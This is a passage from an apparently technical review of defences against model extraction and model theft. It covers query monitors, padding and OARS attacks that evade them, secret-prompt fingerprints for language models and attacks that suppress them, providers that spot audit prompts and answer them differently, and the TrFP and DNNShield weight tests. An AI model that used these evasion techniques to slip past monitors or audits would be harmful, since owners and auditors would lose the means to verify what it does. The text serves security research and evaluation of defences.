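FDINet also raises false alarms, which add up over many queries. On CIFAR-10, its false positive rate reached 4.1% per batch of 50 queries. At that rate, an honest client who sends 50,000 queries, or 1,000 batches, would set off about 41 alarms. With batches of 500, the experiment produced no false positives.

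### Two attacks by a thief who knows FDINet

In the first attack, the thief knows the method and has some of the owner's training images to use as anchors. Before sending a query, the thief alters it slightly to make its features more like an anchor's. The thief cannot see the features in the owner's network, so they use features from a public pretrained network instead.

The resulting drop in detection was slight on traffic signs but large on CIFAR-10, where the detection rate fell from 80% to 32% for Knockoff and from 82% to 43% for a related attack. On images of skin cancer, detection of Knockoff fell from 89% to 56%. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call the drop slight. This evasion needs no additional queries and no knowledge of the threshold. In this experiment, they did not measure how good a copy the altered queries would produce, so the thief's copy may have been less accurate.

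In the second attack, the thief knows the whole algorithm and the secret threshold, and hides 50,000 useful queries among harmless ones. The experiment raised the share of harmless queries ten percentage points at a time until FDINet classified the batches as honest.

The thief added between 75,025 and 240,634 harmless queries to the original 50,000, for a total of about 125,000 to 291,000. Traffic therefore grew by 150% to 481%. The paper gives the overhead as 252% to 581%, but the percentages in its table are the total divided by 50,000, and the lowest is 250%, not 252%.

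A little algebra shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the classifier flags a share *a* of copying queries and a share *b* of honest ones, and the alarm threshold is *τ*. If a fraction *u* of the thief's traffic is useful, the flagged share is *au* + *b*(1 − *u*). To stay under the threshold on average, the thief needs

*u* < (*τ* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If the classifier flags every copying query and 20% of honest ones, and the threshold is 0.5, then at most 37.5% of a thief's traffic can be copying queries. To send 50,000 of them, the thief would need about 133,000 queries in all. A thief who did not know the threshold might assume 0.4 to be safe, which would take 200,000. In this example, hiding the threshold would make the thief send about 67,000 more queries.

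FDINet has a second detector for thieves who spread their queries over several accounts. It compares the feature distances of two clients and treats them as partners if it finds no significant difference. Yao and colleagues report an accuracy above 91%. But to save time, FDINet compares only clients that the first detector has flagged, so padding that works against the first detector also avoids the second.

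### Whether a higher bill counts as security

Juuti and colleagues, who designed PRADA, had run a similar padding test. They cited Kerckhoffs's principle and gave the attacker the threshold, although they wrote that it "is supposed to be secret". In their test of HODA, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 benign images to mix with the copying queries as padding, repeating them as necessary. HODA still caught most attacks when it examined enough queries, but it did not reliably catch Knockoff on CIFAR-10 once padding made up 90% of the traffic.

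The table compares the three detectors on the same scale. The prices assume a charge of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, which is typical for image classification services according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023).

| Test | Useful queries | Total with padding | Multiple | Price of the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, lowest | 1,600 | 6,364 | 4.0 | $5–7 |
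| PRADA, highest | 10,000 | 109,990 | 11.0 | $100–150 |
| FDINet, lowest | 50,000 | 125,025 | 2.5 | $75–113 |
| FDINet, highest | 50,000 | 290,634 | 5.8 | $241–361 |
| HODA, 90% padding | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10.0 | $450–675 |

PRADA's figures are estimates, because Juuti and colleagues calculated which distances the thief would need without creating images that had them. When they did try to create such images, adding noise did not evade PRADA, and a search soon needed thousands of candidates to find one that worked. Padding would therefore take more work than the table suggests, although a thief could switch to photographs instead.

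Ciphers also protect data by making attacks take more computation, so raising the attacker's bill can count as security in principle. But each additional bit of a key doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the owner, and FDINet's largest multiple, 5.8, is equivalent to only about two and a half bits. A few hundred dollars will not deter anyone who wants a commercially valuable model.

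The owner could force the thief to send more queries by lowering the threshold. In the example above, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the number of queries needed from 133,000 to 400,000. But about 3% of honest batches of 50 would then set off an alarm, compared with roughly one in two million before. Larger batches would reduce these false alarms, except for honest clients who naturally send unusual images.

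The FDINet experiment also assumes the thief has a large stock of honest images. Evading detection on CIFAR-10 took at least 77,732 of them, more than the 60,000 in the whole dataset. A thief with that many suitable images could send only those, which FDINet treats as honest, and train the copy on the answers. Juuti and colleagues found natural images more efficient than synthetic ones for copying a model's answers. Since the thief can train on the answers to this padding too, counting it all as overhead overstates how many extra queries evasion requires. HODA's limit of 1,000 honest images is more realistic, but at 90% padding the thief would send each one about 450 times, which a simple check for duplicates would detect.

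With language models, the value of padding depends on what the thief wants to learn. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) trained small student models on campaigns of mathematics questions padded with ordinary chat prompts. The students learned nothing useful from the chat prompts, so a campaign that was half padding worked about as well as one half its size. One student started at 3.5% on a set of mathematics problems and kept improving with more data, and padding lowered its score by three or four percentage points at every query budget. Another student stopped improving within 100 queries, so padding had no measurable effect on it.

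A single multiple is therefore a poor measure of how secure a monitor is. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that anyone proposing a defence should state the attacker's query budget, data budget and way of using the interface. They were writing about defences that alter a model's answers, but the FDINet test shows that the same details matter when judging a monitor. Its thief could not have sent all 50,000 useful queries undetected with a budget of 100,000 queries, but would have succeeded on every task with 300,000.

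### What a block reveals

In all three padding tests, the thief started with the information needed to evade detection. Experiments on a related kind of monitor show how an attacker can learn this information from the monitor's reactions.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is designed to stop people from creating adversarial examples. An attacker without access to a model's weights usually creates them by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one image and watching how the answers change. Blacklight rejects a query that is too similar to any earlier one, even if the two came from different accounts.

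To compare images quickly, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short overlapping strips and turns each strip into a number with a one-way hash function. The 50 highest numbers become the image's fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if more than half of these numbers match an earlier fingerprint. The hash includes a secret random value, called a salt, which the provider can replace every day. The method is public and the salt works as a key, so the design seems to apply Kerckhoffs's principle well. No attack succeeded against it in the original tests.

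Feng and colleagues defeated Blacklight without finding the salt. Their method, OARS, uses the service's rejections to adjust its queries. It first sends noisy versions of an image and counts how many are rejected, to estimate the smallest amount of noise that avoids most rejections. It then runs an ordinary attack with changes of that size, and whenever the service rejects a query, it tries another random version.

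An attacker using OARS did not need to know which defence the service used, or whether it used one. With OARS, the best attacks went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding against four defences, including Blacklight. One attack on a CIFAR-10 model protected by Blacklight succeeded 99% of the time and took about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 on an unprotected model. The extra queries cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, an attack on a model with 1,000 classes, they cost about $18.

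Changing Blacklight's configuration helped little. When Feng and colleagues lowered the similarity needed for Blacklight to reject an image, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Under four other combinations of strip length and rounding, every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. Running Blacklight together with a second defence did not stop OARS, because OARS adapts to whatever the combined system rejects.

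The salt was a good secret, but OARS didn't need it. Blacklight's security depended on how different two images had to be to avoid detection, and each rejection gave the attacker information about this. A provider that bans accounts reveals less, because the attacker loses an account for each piece of information, but accounts are usually cheap. Against an older defence that used bans, the attacks in the same study needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average.

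A thief could find FDINet's threshold in much the same way, by using ten accounts, each with a different share of padding. At 500 queries per account, this would take 5,000 queries, far fewer than the 67,000 that a hidden threshold added in the earlier example. No one appears to have run this experiment on FDINet, and random variation would make the result less certain near the threshold. Evasion is also easier when copying a model than in the attacks OARS improves, because a thief does not need thousands of versions of the same image.

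The provider can instead hide its reaction. Juuti and colleagues suggested giving a flagged client the model's second or third choice of class. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) makes a similar proposal for language models, because refusals and bans "immediately tip off the adversary". The provider keeps answering flagged users but degrades the answers to make them less useful for training. The paper assumes that a separate classifier detects these users.

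A careful thief can still look for signs of a hidden reaction. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that an attacker could send the same query several times and compare the responses. The thief could also ask questions with known answers, or compare the answers that two accounts receive. These tests take longer than noticing a ban, and the provider could slow them further by delaying the degraded answers or varying the threshold at random. But an honest user flagged by mistake would get worse answers without being told, and so would not know to appeal.

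### Detectors for language-model traffic

PRADA does not transfer well to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran PRADA's original procedure on queries to language models. The procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it was about as accurate as random guessing.

Their own detector compares whole batches of traffic. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far the lists for 1,500 new queries are, as a group, from those for samples of past honest traffic. The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks, by comparing honest samples with each other and taking the score that 95% of these comparisons stay below.

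In tests on 14 combinations of attacks and normal traffic, MMD flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch made up entirely of copying queries. It also held up well when copying queries were padded with honest ones, catching 93.7% of batches in which one query in ten was a copying query and 59% when it was one in twenty. At one in twenty, a thief would have to send a million queries to get 50,000 useful ones, and would risk detection in each of the 667 batches. However, results varied widely around the average. Copying queries taken from Wikipedia text were harder to detect than those built from templates, so a thief who chose the right material would face a lower risk.

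Detection also depends on batch size. On five of the combinations, when one query in twenty was a copying query, MMD caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. A thief could exploit this by sending few queries from each account. The provider would then have to pool traffic from many accounts, which mixes the thief's queries with everyone else's.

Liu and colleagues tested MMD against a thief who knows how the detector computes its score and chooses queries that keep it low. They tried only one attack, on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When one query in twenty was a copying query, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one selection method and to 78% with another. At one in ten or more, MMD still caught every batch. Choosing queries this way also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. These results are encouraging, but Liu and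 colleagues write that a stronger attacker could search a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them, and they do not present MMD as a complete defence against someone who knows everything about it.

A patient thief who knows the method could add copying queries to the sample of honest traffic that MMD uses for comparison, which providers need to update as normal use changes. When copying queries made up 5% of the sample, MMD flagged 62.7% of honest batches but only 0.3% of batches with the same 5% share of copying queries, because the thief's mixture had become the baseline. To prevent this, the provider has to control what enters the sample, and keeping the threshold secret would not help.

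*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) assumes a much better-informed attacker, although its monitor is meant to detect harmful answers, not copying. Only the provider's key is secret. The attacker knows the base model, the monitoring algorithm and the distribution from which the provider draws the key, and has unlimited queries and computing power. But the attacker gets no feedback from the monitor, so practice does not improve the chance of evading it. A provider that bans flagged accounts gives the attacker feedback, so it could not rely on that assumption.

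## Secret test prompts that identify stolen language models

Query monitoring cannot help an owner whose model files have leaked, because the thief no longer needs the owner's interface. In 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately for early access. Nasery, Contente and colleagues cite this leak in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) as an example of why owners want a way to recognise their models. If someone runs a leaked model as a paid service, the owner can usually only send it prompts and read the answers.

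For many owners, the best option is to train the model before release to give set answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspect service later gives those answers when sent the prompts, it is probably running the owner's model.

### How an owner plants the prompts

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early scheme of this kind, which uses ten secret prompts. Each prompt contains the word "FINGERPRINT" and a string of random-looking characters taken from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens. A fingerprinted model answers all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner keeps the prompts private but can make the answer public.

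The strings are deliberately odd so that nobody types one by accident or guesses it. The owner trains the model on the ten prompts mixed with about fifty ordinary instructions, which keep it from answering other prompts with nonsense. In the best version for testing through an interface, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models still gave the set answer to every prompt, and the twelfth gave it to three quarters of them.

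*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a scheme, designed by Microsoft researchers, with a different answer for each prompt. The model's owner starts with a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The owner then puts each question, together with the whole set of questions, through a one-way hash function, and the last byte of the result determines the answer. This prevents the owner from choosing convenient question-answer pairs afterwards, which makes false ownership claims harder.

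To test a suspect model, the owner asks it ten questions and claims it as their own if at least two replies begin with the expected words. If unrelated models begin a reply with those words once in 1,000 questions, the owner will falsely accuse about 4.5 in 100,000 of them.

Russinovich and colleagues assume that the thief knows the whole algorithm. In their hardest test, the thief used another model, GPT-4o, to reword every reply. Two of the ten questions still worked, the minimum needed for a claim. But if each question has a one-in-five chance of working, another set of ten would produce at least two matches only about 62% of the time. The researchers add that rewording every reply is expensive, and that a thief with a good enough rewording model might as well use that model instead of the stolen one.

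### Attacks by a host who has read the paper

Nasery and colleagues looked for attacks that need fewer resources and tried them on ten schemes, including these two. They assume that the thief hosts the stolen model, has no other model of the same quality, and can reproduce the fingerprinting method but doesn't know the owner's prompts or random choices. Their attacks exploit four weaknesses that the schemes share.

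The most common weakness is word-for-word checking. Many schemes look for the preset answer at the start of the reply, so a host can evade them by keeping the model from using its most likely opening words. Owners can instead look for the answer anywhere in the reply, which cut the share of test prompts that failed from 80% to 38% against the simplest attack on instructional fingerprints. Stronger attacks, which also block words similar to the suspected answer, defeated this looser check too.

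Blocking words in every reply makes the service worse for ordinary users. The host can avoid much of this damage by blocking words only when the model assigns them unusually high probability, as it does for answers it has memorised exactly. The owner can't easily prevent this by training the model to memorise the answers less strongly, because weakly memorised answers are more likely to disappear when the thief fine-tunes the model.

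Other schemes use near-gibberish prompts, which their designers find by searching for strings that make a model give an unusual answer. With a small public language model, the host can distinguish these prompts from real users' messages almost perfectly and refuse to answer them.

The last weakness is that a scheme can leave statistical traces in the text a model generates. In one scheme, the owner trains the model to favour certain words when it answers questions on a subject such as medicine, and tests for that preference. The preference also leaked into about 35% of texts generated from common English opening words, which gave the host enough text to estimate many of the favoured words and suppress them.

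The table gives results for the looser checks where Nasery and colleagues tried them. Quality is the model's average score on four benchmarks, relative to its score without the attack.

| Scheme | What the owner tests | Prompts that failed | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | Random strings with one set answer | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Questions with answers picked by a hash | 95% | Under 6% |
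| Perinucleus | Ordinary questions with plausible but unlikely answers | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit fingerprints | Natural questions with longer set answers | 100% | About 5% |
| FPEdit | Short phrases edited into the model | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about invented novels | About 95% on one model, 70% on another | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | Near-gibberish prompts | 100% | Almost none |
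| Domain-specific watermark | A preference for certain words | 65% | About 8% |

The paper's abstract says the attacks can bypass all ten schemes completely, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Its summary table gives 100% for Chain & Hash and FPEdit, but those figures are for stricter checks. The tests also covered only fairly small models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and none that use tools or reason at length.

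The failure rates also measure how many individual prompts stop working, not how often the owner fails to identify a stolen model. Suppose 5% of Chain & Hash questions still work after the attack. An owner who asks ten has about a 9% chance of getting the two matches needed. With 100 questions, the chance of at least three matches is about 88%. An unrelated model would produce three or more about 0.015% of the time at the original rate of one chance match in 1,000, though searching the whole reply for a match would raise that rate. Asking more questions can therefore overcome an attack that suppresses 95% of the answers, but not one that suppresses all of them.

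### What the host needed to know

Knowing the method was enough for a host to defeat most of the schemes. The host didn't need to know which prompts were secret, because the attacks relied on features that any prompt or answer made by the same method would have. A host who didn't know which scheme the owner used could filter out gibberish and suppress overconfident answers, with some loss of quality.

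The host must decide how aggressively to suppress answers without seeing the results on the owner's prompts. But because the method is public, the host can plant other prompts in a test model and tune the suppression on those.

Nasery and colleagues advise designers to make test prompts indistinguishable from users' messages and to avoid answers that stand out in the model's output probabilities. They also advise against checks that depend on exact repetition. They recommend fingerprints that are independent of each other and that nobody can discover by prompting the model.

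EditMF gives some support for this advice. The model's owner can ask for the name of the hero of an invented novel in several wordings, and accept the name anywhere in the reply. With four wordings per fact, about 30% of the facts survived the best attack on one model, but only about 5% on the other.

Later designs have followed the advice unevenly. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads an owner's signature over the meaning of many answers to natural prompts, so the owner can recover it even if some answers fail or change. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) also tries to make its prompts look natural, but still checks whether the reply begins with a set answer. It assumes an easier opponent than Nasery and colleagues did, a thief who may suspect a fingerprint but does not know its form.

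### Each check uses up prompts

The host can log every prompt the owner sends, so even a prompt that no filter can recognise may be usable for only one check. *iSeal* points out that in a lawsuit the owner may also have to show at least one prompt and its answer to the accused thief.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) conclude that in the worst case a prompt becomes public, and therefore useless, after one test. They therefore plant far more prompts, putting 24,576 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without a significant drop in its performance. Earlier schemes with natural prompts damaged the model after about 256.

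The improvement came mainly from choosing better answers. Training a model to answer a natural question with a random word requires a large change to its behaviour. The Perinucleus method instead ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together cover 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. The answer is unusual enough to recognise but still makes sense, so teaching it to the model changes the model's behaviour less.

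Planting more prompts makes each one less likely to survive fine-tuning, although the total number that survive increases. After fine-tuning on a standard instruction dataset, the model still gave about 77% of the planted answers when it had learned 1,024, and just over 60% when it had learned 8,192.

An owner can use these figures to estimate how long a stock of prompts will last. Suppose the owner plants 8,192 prompts, 60% still work in a stolen copy, and an unrelated model gives the set answer 10% of the time. The paper measured rates much lower than 10% for most public models it tested.

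| Prompts per check | Matches needed | Copies caught | Unrelated models accused | Checks before the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 83% | 0.16% | 819 |
| 20 | 7 | 99% | 0.24% | 409 |

If the owner tests 20 services every week with 20 new prompts each, the stock of prompts runs out in about 20 weeks. If the hosts do not share their logs, the owner can send the same 20 prompts to all of them each week, and the stock lasts almost eight years.

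These error rates depend on the 10% assumption. Perinucleus secretly picks the set answer at random from three possible words, so its mathematical guarantee is only that an unrelated model gives that answer at most a third of the time, on average over the random choice. At that rate, 20 prompts would not reliably separate copies from unrelated models.

A larger stock of prompts also doesn't fix the weaknesses they all share. The later attack paper, which has the same lead author, included Perinucleus among its ten schemes. Its attack suppressed every set answer in a Perinucleus model with 16 prompts, so an owner with thousands of unused prompts could still get no matches.

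An owner who has used up the planted prompts can still test stolen copies with a scheme that, like LLMPrint, finds its prompts in an unmodified model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes multiple-choice questions and searches for added text that switches the model from its usual answer to a particular unlikely one. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, each prompt took about 20 minutes to make, so a new set of 20 would take less than seven hours.

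Wu and colleagues also tested a leak of half the prompts. The thief trained the copy on the leaked prompts to remove the unusual answers, mixing in ordinary questions to preserve its quality. With enough training, none of the leaked prompts worked. But in two versions of the scheme that scatter the added text through the question, most of the other prompts still worked, at least 70% in one version and 80% in the other. A partial leak therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole set useless, although a thief who knows the method could generate many more prompts of the same kind to train on.

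Their prompts may also identify some distilled models, whose makers never had the original model's files. Wu and colleagues trained a model on another model's answers to 2,472 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Its AUC against unrelated models rose from 0.31 to 0.88, meaning it scored higher than about seven in eight of them. But they tested only one distilled model, and it was trained on the same type of question that the test uses.

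### Hosts that recognise a test

A host who recognises a test can answer it differently from ordinary queries. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, studied this problem in image classifiers, for tampering rather than theft. An owner pays a provider to run a model and wants to check that the provider hasn't altered it. A dishonest provider can keep the original to answer test images and serve an altered model to everyone else.

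Test designers choose images whose labels are especially likely to change if someone alters the model, so that a few queries are enough. The paradox is that this sensitivity can identify the tests. A provider can make an altered copy and flag any image that it labels differently from the original. If the labels of a share *s* of test images and a share *g* of ordinary images change, the provider's accuracy, counting both groups equally, is

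(*s* + 1 − *g*) / 2.

For one method, SDBF, these shares were 49.4% and 7.1%, so the provider would be correct about 71% of the time without knowing any of the secret images.

Trained detectors did much better, because the images also had other unusual features. The table shows how many test images these detectors caught when the provider knew the method, and when they had trained only on the other four methods. The last two columns give the average number of queries the owner must send to see ten changed labels, before and after a provider who knows the method filters out suspected tests.

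| Test images | Caught, method known | Caught, method unfamiliar | Queries before filtering | Queries after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 99.9% | 100% | 22 | 61,400 |
| SDBF | 100% | 100% | 20 | At least 450,000 |
| SSF | 99.8% | 98.0% | 77 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 54.4% | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 65.7% | 48 | 1,651 |
| Ordinary images | 1.2% wrongly flagged | 3–4% wrongly flagged | 141 | 143 |

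The owner would do better to send ordinary images if the provider knows the method. Keeping the choice of method secret helped only when the method differed enough from those the provider had studied. In the case most favourable to the owner, the provider looked for MiSentry images while the owner used PublicCheck, and the owner needed only 44 queries.

Hoque and colleagues then designed test images that were harder to recognise. The detector caught 60% of them, or 76% excluding those their method failed to alter. But the successfully altered images were barely more sensitive than ordinary ones, and the owner would need about 140 queries, almost as many as with ordinary images.

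Dishonest providers of language models can also evade detection without recognising individual tests. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied providers who advertise an expensive model but serve a cheaper one. They fine-tuned the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one on the kinds of prompts that identity tests use. The provider knew how the tester chose prompts and classified the replies, but not the exact prompts. The cheaper models consistently passed several standard tests and remained useful for ordinary work.

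Zhang and colleagues explain part of this result with a theorem about a single layer of a model. It shows that a small adjustment can imitate a larger model well if the test prompts vary in only a few ways. More varied prompts would make imitation harder. Zhang and colleagues assume the provider knows the audit method because, they argue, users can't trust an audit unless its method is public.

A thief hosting a stolen model has an easier goal than either of these providers. The thief only has to give the tester answers that look innocent, such as a refusal or a reply from an unrelated model, rather than the original model's answers. But mistaking a customer for a tester does more harm. Hoque and colleagues' provider can give a wrongly flagged customer the original model's answer, which is as good as what the customer paid for, while a thief who sends the customer's question to a weaker model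 provides a worse service. The closer the owner's prompts are to ordinary questions, the more often the thief has to do this.

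## TrFP and DNNShield: publishing the method and keeping little or nothing secret

Nasery and colleagues' attacks on secret prompts work because the thief controls the service that answers the prompts. If the owner can get the suspect model's files, perhaps because the thief has released them, the owner can run the test on their own machine and the thief never sees the inputs. TrFP and DNNShield both need this access, but they need much less secrecy. TrFP keeps only its probes secret, and DNNShield has no secrets at all.

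### How TrFP recognises a copy

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TrFP, a test for stolen language-model weights. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which changes the model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers. TrFP measures these changes.

An earlier method, REEF, compares the lists themselves. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged all 672 pairs of unrelated models in Tang and colleagues' main test. The problem is partly statistical, since with 200 inputs and lists of 8,192 numbers, even random data scored 0.976 on REEF's similarity measure. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with each other, probably because models trained on similar text represent it similarly.

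In TrFP, the owner runs the same 200 probes through both models. If *h*₀ is the state before the first layer and *h*ₗ the state after *l* layers, TrFP calculates three numbers for each probe and layer:

- the size of the layer's change relative to the current state, |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ| / |*h*ₗ|
- how much this relative size differs from the previous layer's
- the distance from the starting state, |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*₀|

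For each probe, the method then subtracts the layer's average change over all probes and divides by the typical spread. If a layer changes the state by 20% on average but by 25% for one probe, the fingerprint has a positive value for that probe at that layer. The fingerprint therefore records which probe texts produce unusually large or small changes, and at which layers.

To compare two models, TrFP computes the cosine similarity between their three numbers for each probe and layer, then averages the results. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposites. If the average is 0.5 or more, TrFP classifies one model as derived from the other. Reordering the numbers inside a model does not change the score, because TrFP uses only lengths.

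Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from the same seven families. TrFP classified every pair correctly, with an average score of 0.887 for related models and 0.248 for unrelated ones. A model trained on another 700 billion tokens still scored 0.9995 against its original. None of the 672 unrelated pairs produced a false positive, but this is weaker evidence than 672 independent tests would be, because seven families can be paired in only 21 ways.

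### The attack on TrFP

Tang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the thief knows the whole extraction and matching procedure. They also test an attack that the MOVE and Holmes papers do not test, in which the thief trains the copy directly against the detector's score.

They attacked Falcon3-7b and Qwen3-1.7b, which have about 7 and 1.7 billion parameters. The thief fine-tunes the copy for 1,000 steps on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, to minimise

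task error + *λ* × TrFP similarity to the original.

The first term keeps the model useful, and *λ* sets how much weight the thief gives to evading the test. Tang and colleagues tried values of 0, 1, 5 and 10. The owner's 200 private probes came from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The thief does not have these probes and so measures similarity on 200 substitutes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to make models repeat common falsehoods.

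Similarity on the thief's probes quickly fell towards −1. Texts that had caused unusually large changes in the original now caused unusually small ones in the copy. Similarity on the owner's probes stayed above 0.5 throughout the attack on both models. A larger *λ* lowered it a little, but the effect soon levelled off while the copy got worse at ordinary tasks. With Falcon3-7b, raising *λ* from 5 to 10 barely reduced similarity on the owner's probes and substantially damaged the model.

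This is good evidence that the probes can act as a key. The test missed an altered copy on probes the thief knew but caught the same copy on probes the thief didn't know. The probes are also easy to replace. The owner only has to pick 200 other texts and run the original model on them, whereas a set of 300 LLMPrint prompts takes about 60 hours on one GPU, according to Hu and colleagues. As with LLMPrint, new probes work on copies that are already stolen. The probes stay secret as long as the owner runs the test. If the thief runs it and hands over the internal states, the thief sees the probes and can also falsify the states.

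### How much depends on the kind of probe

The thief in this experiment trained on factual questions, but the owner tested with statements about minority groups. A real thief could do better by training on ToxiGen, which the paper names as the default source of probes.

Hiding which ToxiGen statements the owner chose would probably add little security. Tang and colleagues found that 100 to 200 probes give almost the same score as 1,000, which makes the test reliable but also means that nearly every selection gives the same result. There are about 2^1,400 ways to choose 200 statements from 10,000, far more than the number of possible 128-bit keys, but a thief who lowered the average similarity across ToxiGen would evade almost all of them. Nobody has published a test of whether training on a few thousand ToxiGen statements would do this.

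The closest evidence comes from LLMPrint, the test described earlier that checks which of two words a model prefers. Hu and colleagues simulated a thief who made 300 prompts and fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B to reverse the copies' preferences. LLMPrint had detected these copies before the attack.

| What the thief knew | Copies still detected |
|---|---|
| The owner's prompts and word pairs | 0% |
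| The method, its settings and the sentence that begins every prompt, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| The general method only | 96.7% |

Hu and colleagues call this strong robustness, but by Kerckhoffs's principle the 16.7% is the result that matters, because the word pairs were supposed to be the key. Keeping them secret saved only one detection in six. Most of the protection in the last row came from also keeping the opening sentence and the settings secret, and the paper publishes both.

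The pool of word pairs is also small, at most 3,800, because LLMPrint draws them from 20 published categories of 20 words, such as animals and drinks. Making a prompt for every pair would take about 760 GPU-hours, so a well-funded thief wouldn't have to guess which pairs were used. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the attack harmed the copies, so some of those that escaped detection may have been poor models.

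*Copy, Right?* (2021) had found something similar with DeepJudge, which tests a suspect image classifier with images altered to fool the owner's model. A thief who had the test images trained a CIFAR-10 copy to evade the black-box tests, and its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 84.8% for the original. New test images, which take about four seconds to make, restored detection. Another thief, who knew only the method, evaded the black-box tests by making the copy harder to fool in general, which lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points. To catch that copy, the owner had to make test images from photographs the model was less sure about.

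An owner can therefore replace leaked probes, but new ones that resemble the old will probably help little. With TrFP, the owner could mix several kinds of text, including some that is unpublished. Tang and colleagues tested five public datasets, covering toxicity, privacy, facts, bias and safety, and a related model scored well above unrelated ones on each.

The attack on TrFP could also have been stronger. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so full fine-tuning might find changes that carry over better to unseen probes. The attack also pushed the copy's score toward −1, although any score below 0.5 is enough. Unrelated models score about 0.25 on average, so a score of −1 would look odd to an owner. A more careful thief would use thousands of varied probes and stop training once the score was typical of an unrelated model. Tang and colleagues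 attacked no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they write that stronger adaptive attacks need further study.

### DNNShield's public identifier

*DNNShield* (Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2024) argues against secret keys because an owner who reveals one to prove a theft can't safely use it again. Its own identifier, which the paper still calls a key, is public from the start.

Before training, the owner inserts extra layers with fixed random numbers into the model. The main type, a Hadamard layer, multiplies each output of the previous layer by its own number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the rest of the model but not these numbers, so later layers adapt to inputs scaled in exactly this way. A second type, for image models, shifts the positions of values within each channel (the output of one learned filter). To check a suspect model, the owner reads the numbers in its extra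 layers and compares them with the originals. Stang and colleagues suggest claiming ownership when the similarity is above 0.8.

The owner also has to show that they chose the numbers first. Stang and colleagues recommend publishing the numbers, or a hash of them, with a verifiable timestamp before training starts.

The layers have little effect on accuracy or training time. A 30-epoch ResNet-18, a common image classifier, scored 97.8% on CIFAR-10 with either type of layer and 98.9% without. These figures include the training images, so the drop in accuracy on new images could be different. On a smaller network, Hadamard layers lengthened training by about 4% and shifting layers by about 13%.

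Crude removal greatly reduces the stolen model's accuracy. When Stang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in a small CIFAR-10 network's Hadamard layers with random ones, accuracy fell from about 70% to 10%, the level of random guessing. Random shifts reduced a similar network's accuracy to about 30%. Replacing just three Hadamard values lowered accuracy by 13 points and left the similarity above 0.99. A vision transformer was less sensitive. Replacing up to 100 values lowered its accuracy by less than one point, but also barely changed the similarity.

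They also tried more deliberate attacks on the Hadamard layers:

| Attack | Similarity of the identifier | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning everything, including the identifier, for ten epochs | Above 0.99 | Still accurate on the thief's images |
| Deleting the smallest 65% of all weights | 0.85 | Accuracy falls below 30% |
| Multiplying the identifier into the layer before it, then fine-tuning | Above 0.99 once the owner extracts it | Not given |
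| Replacing each extra layer with a trainable one | The identifier is gone | 35% on the original training images, down from 80%, and 28 times as many parameters |

The third attack removes the extra layer, but the owner can recover the numbers by dividing the thief's weights by the original ones. The fourth repeated an attack that had worked on an older scheme with trainable identifying layers, known as passports. Here the thief had only the CIFAR-10 test images to train on, and the copy learned those without regaining its accuracy on other images. A thief with more data might do better.

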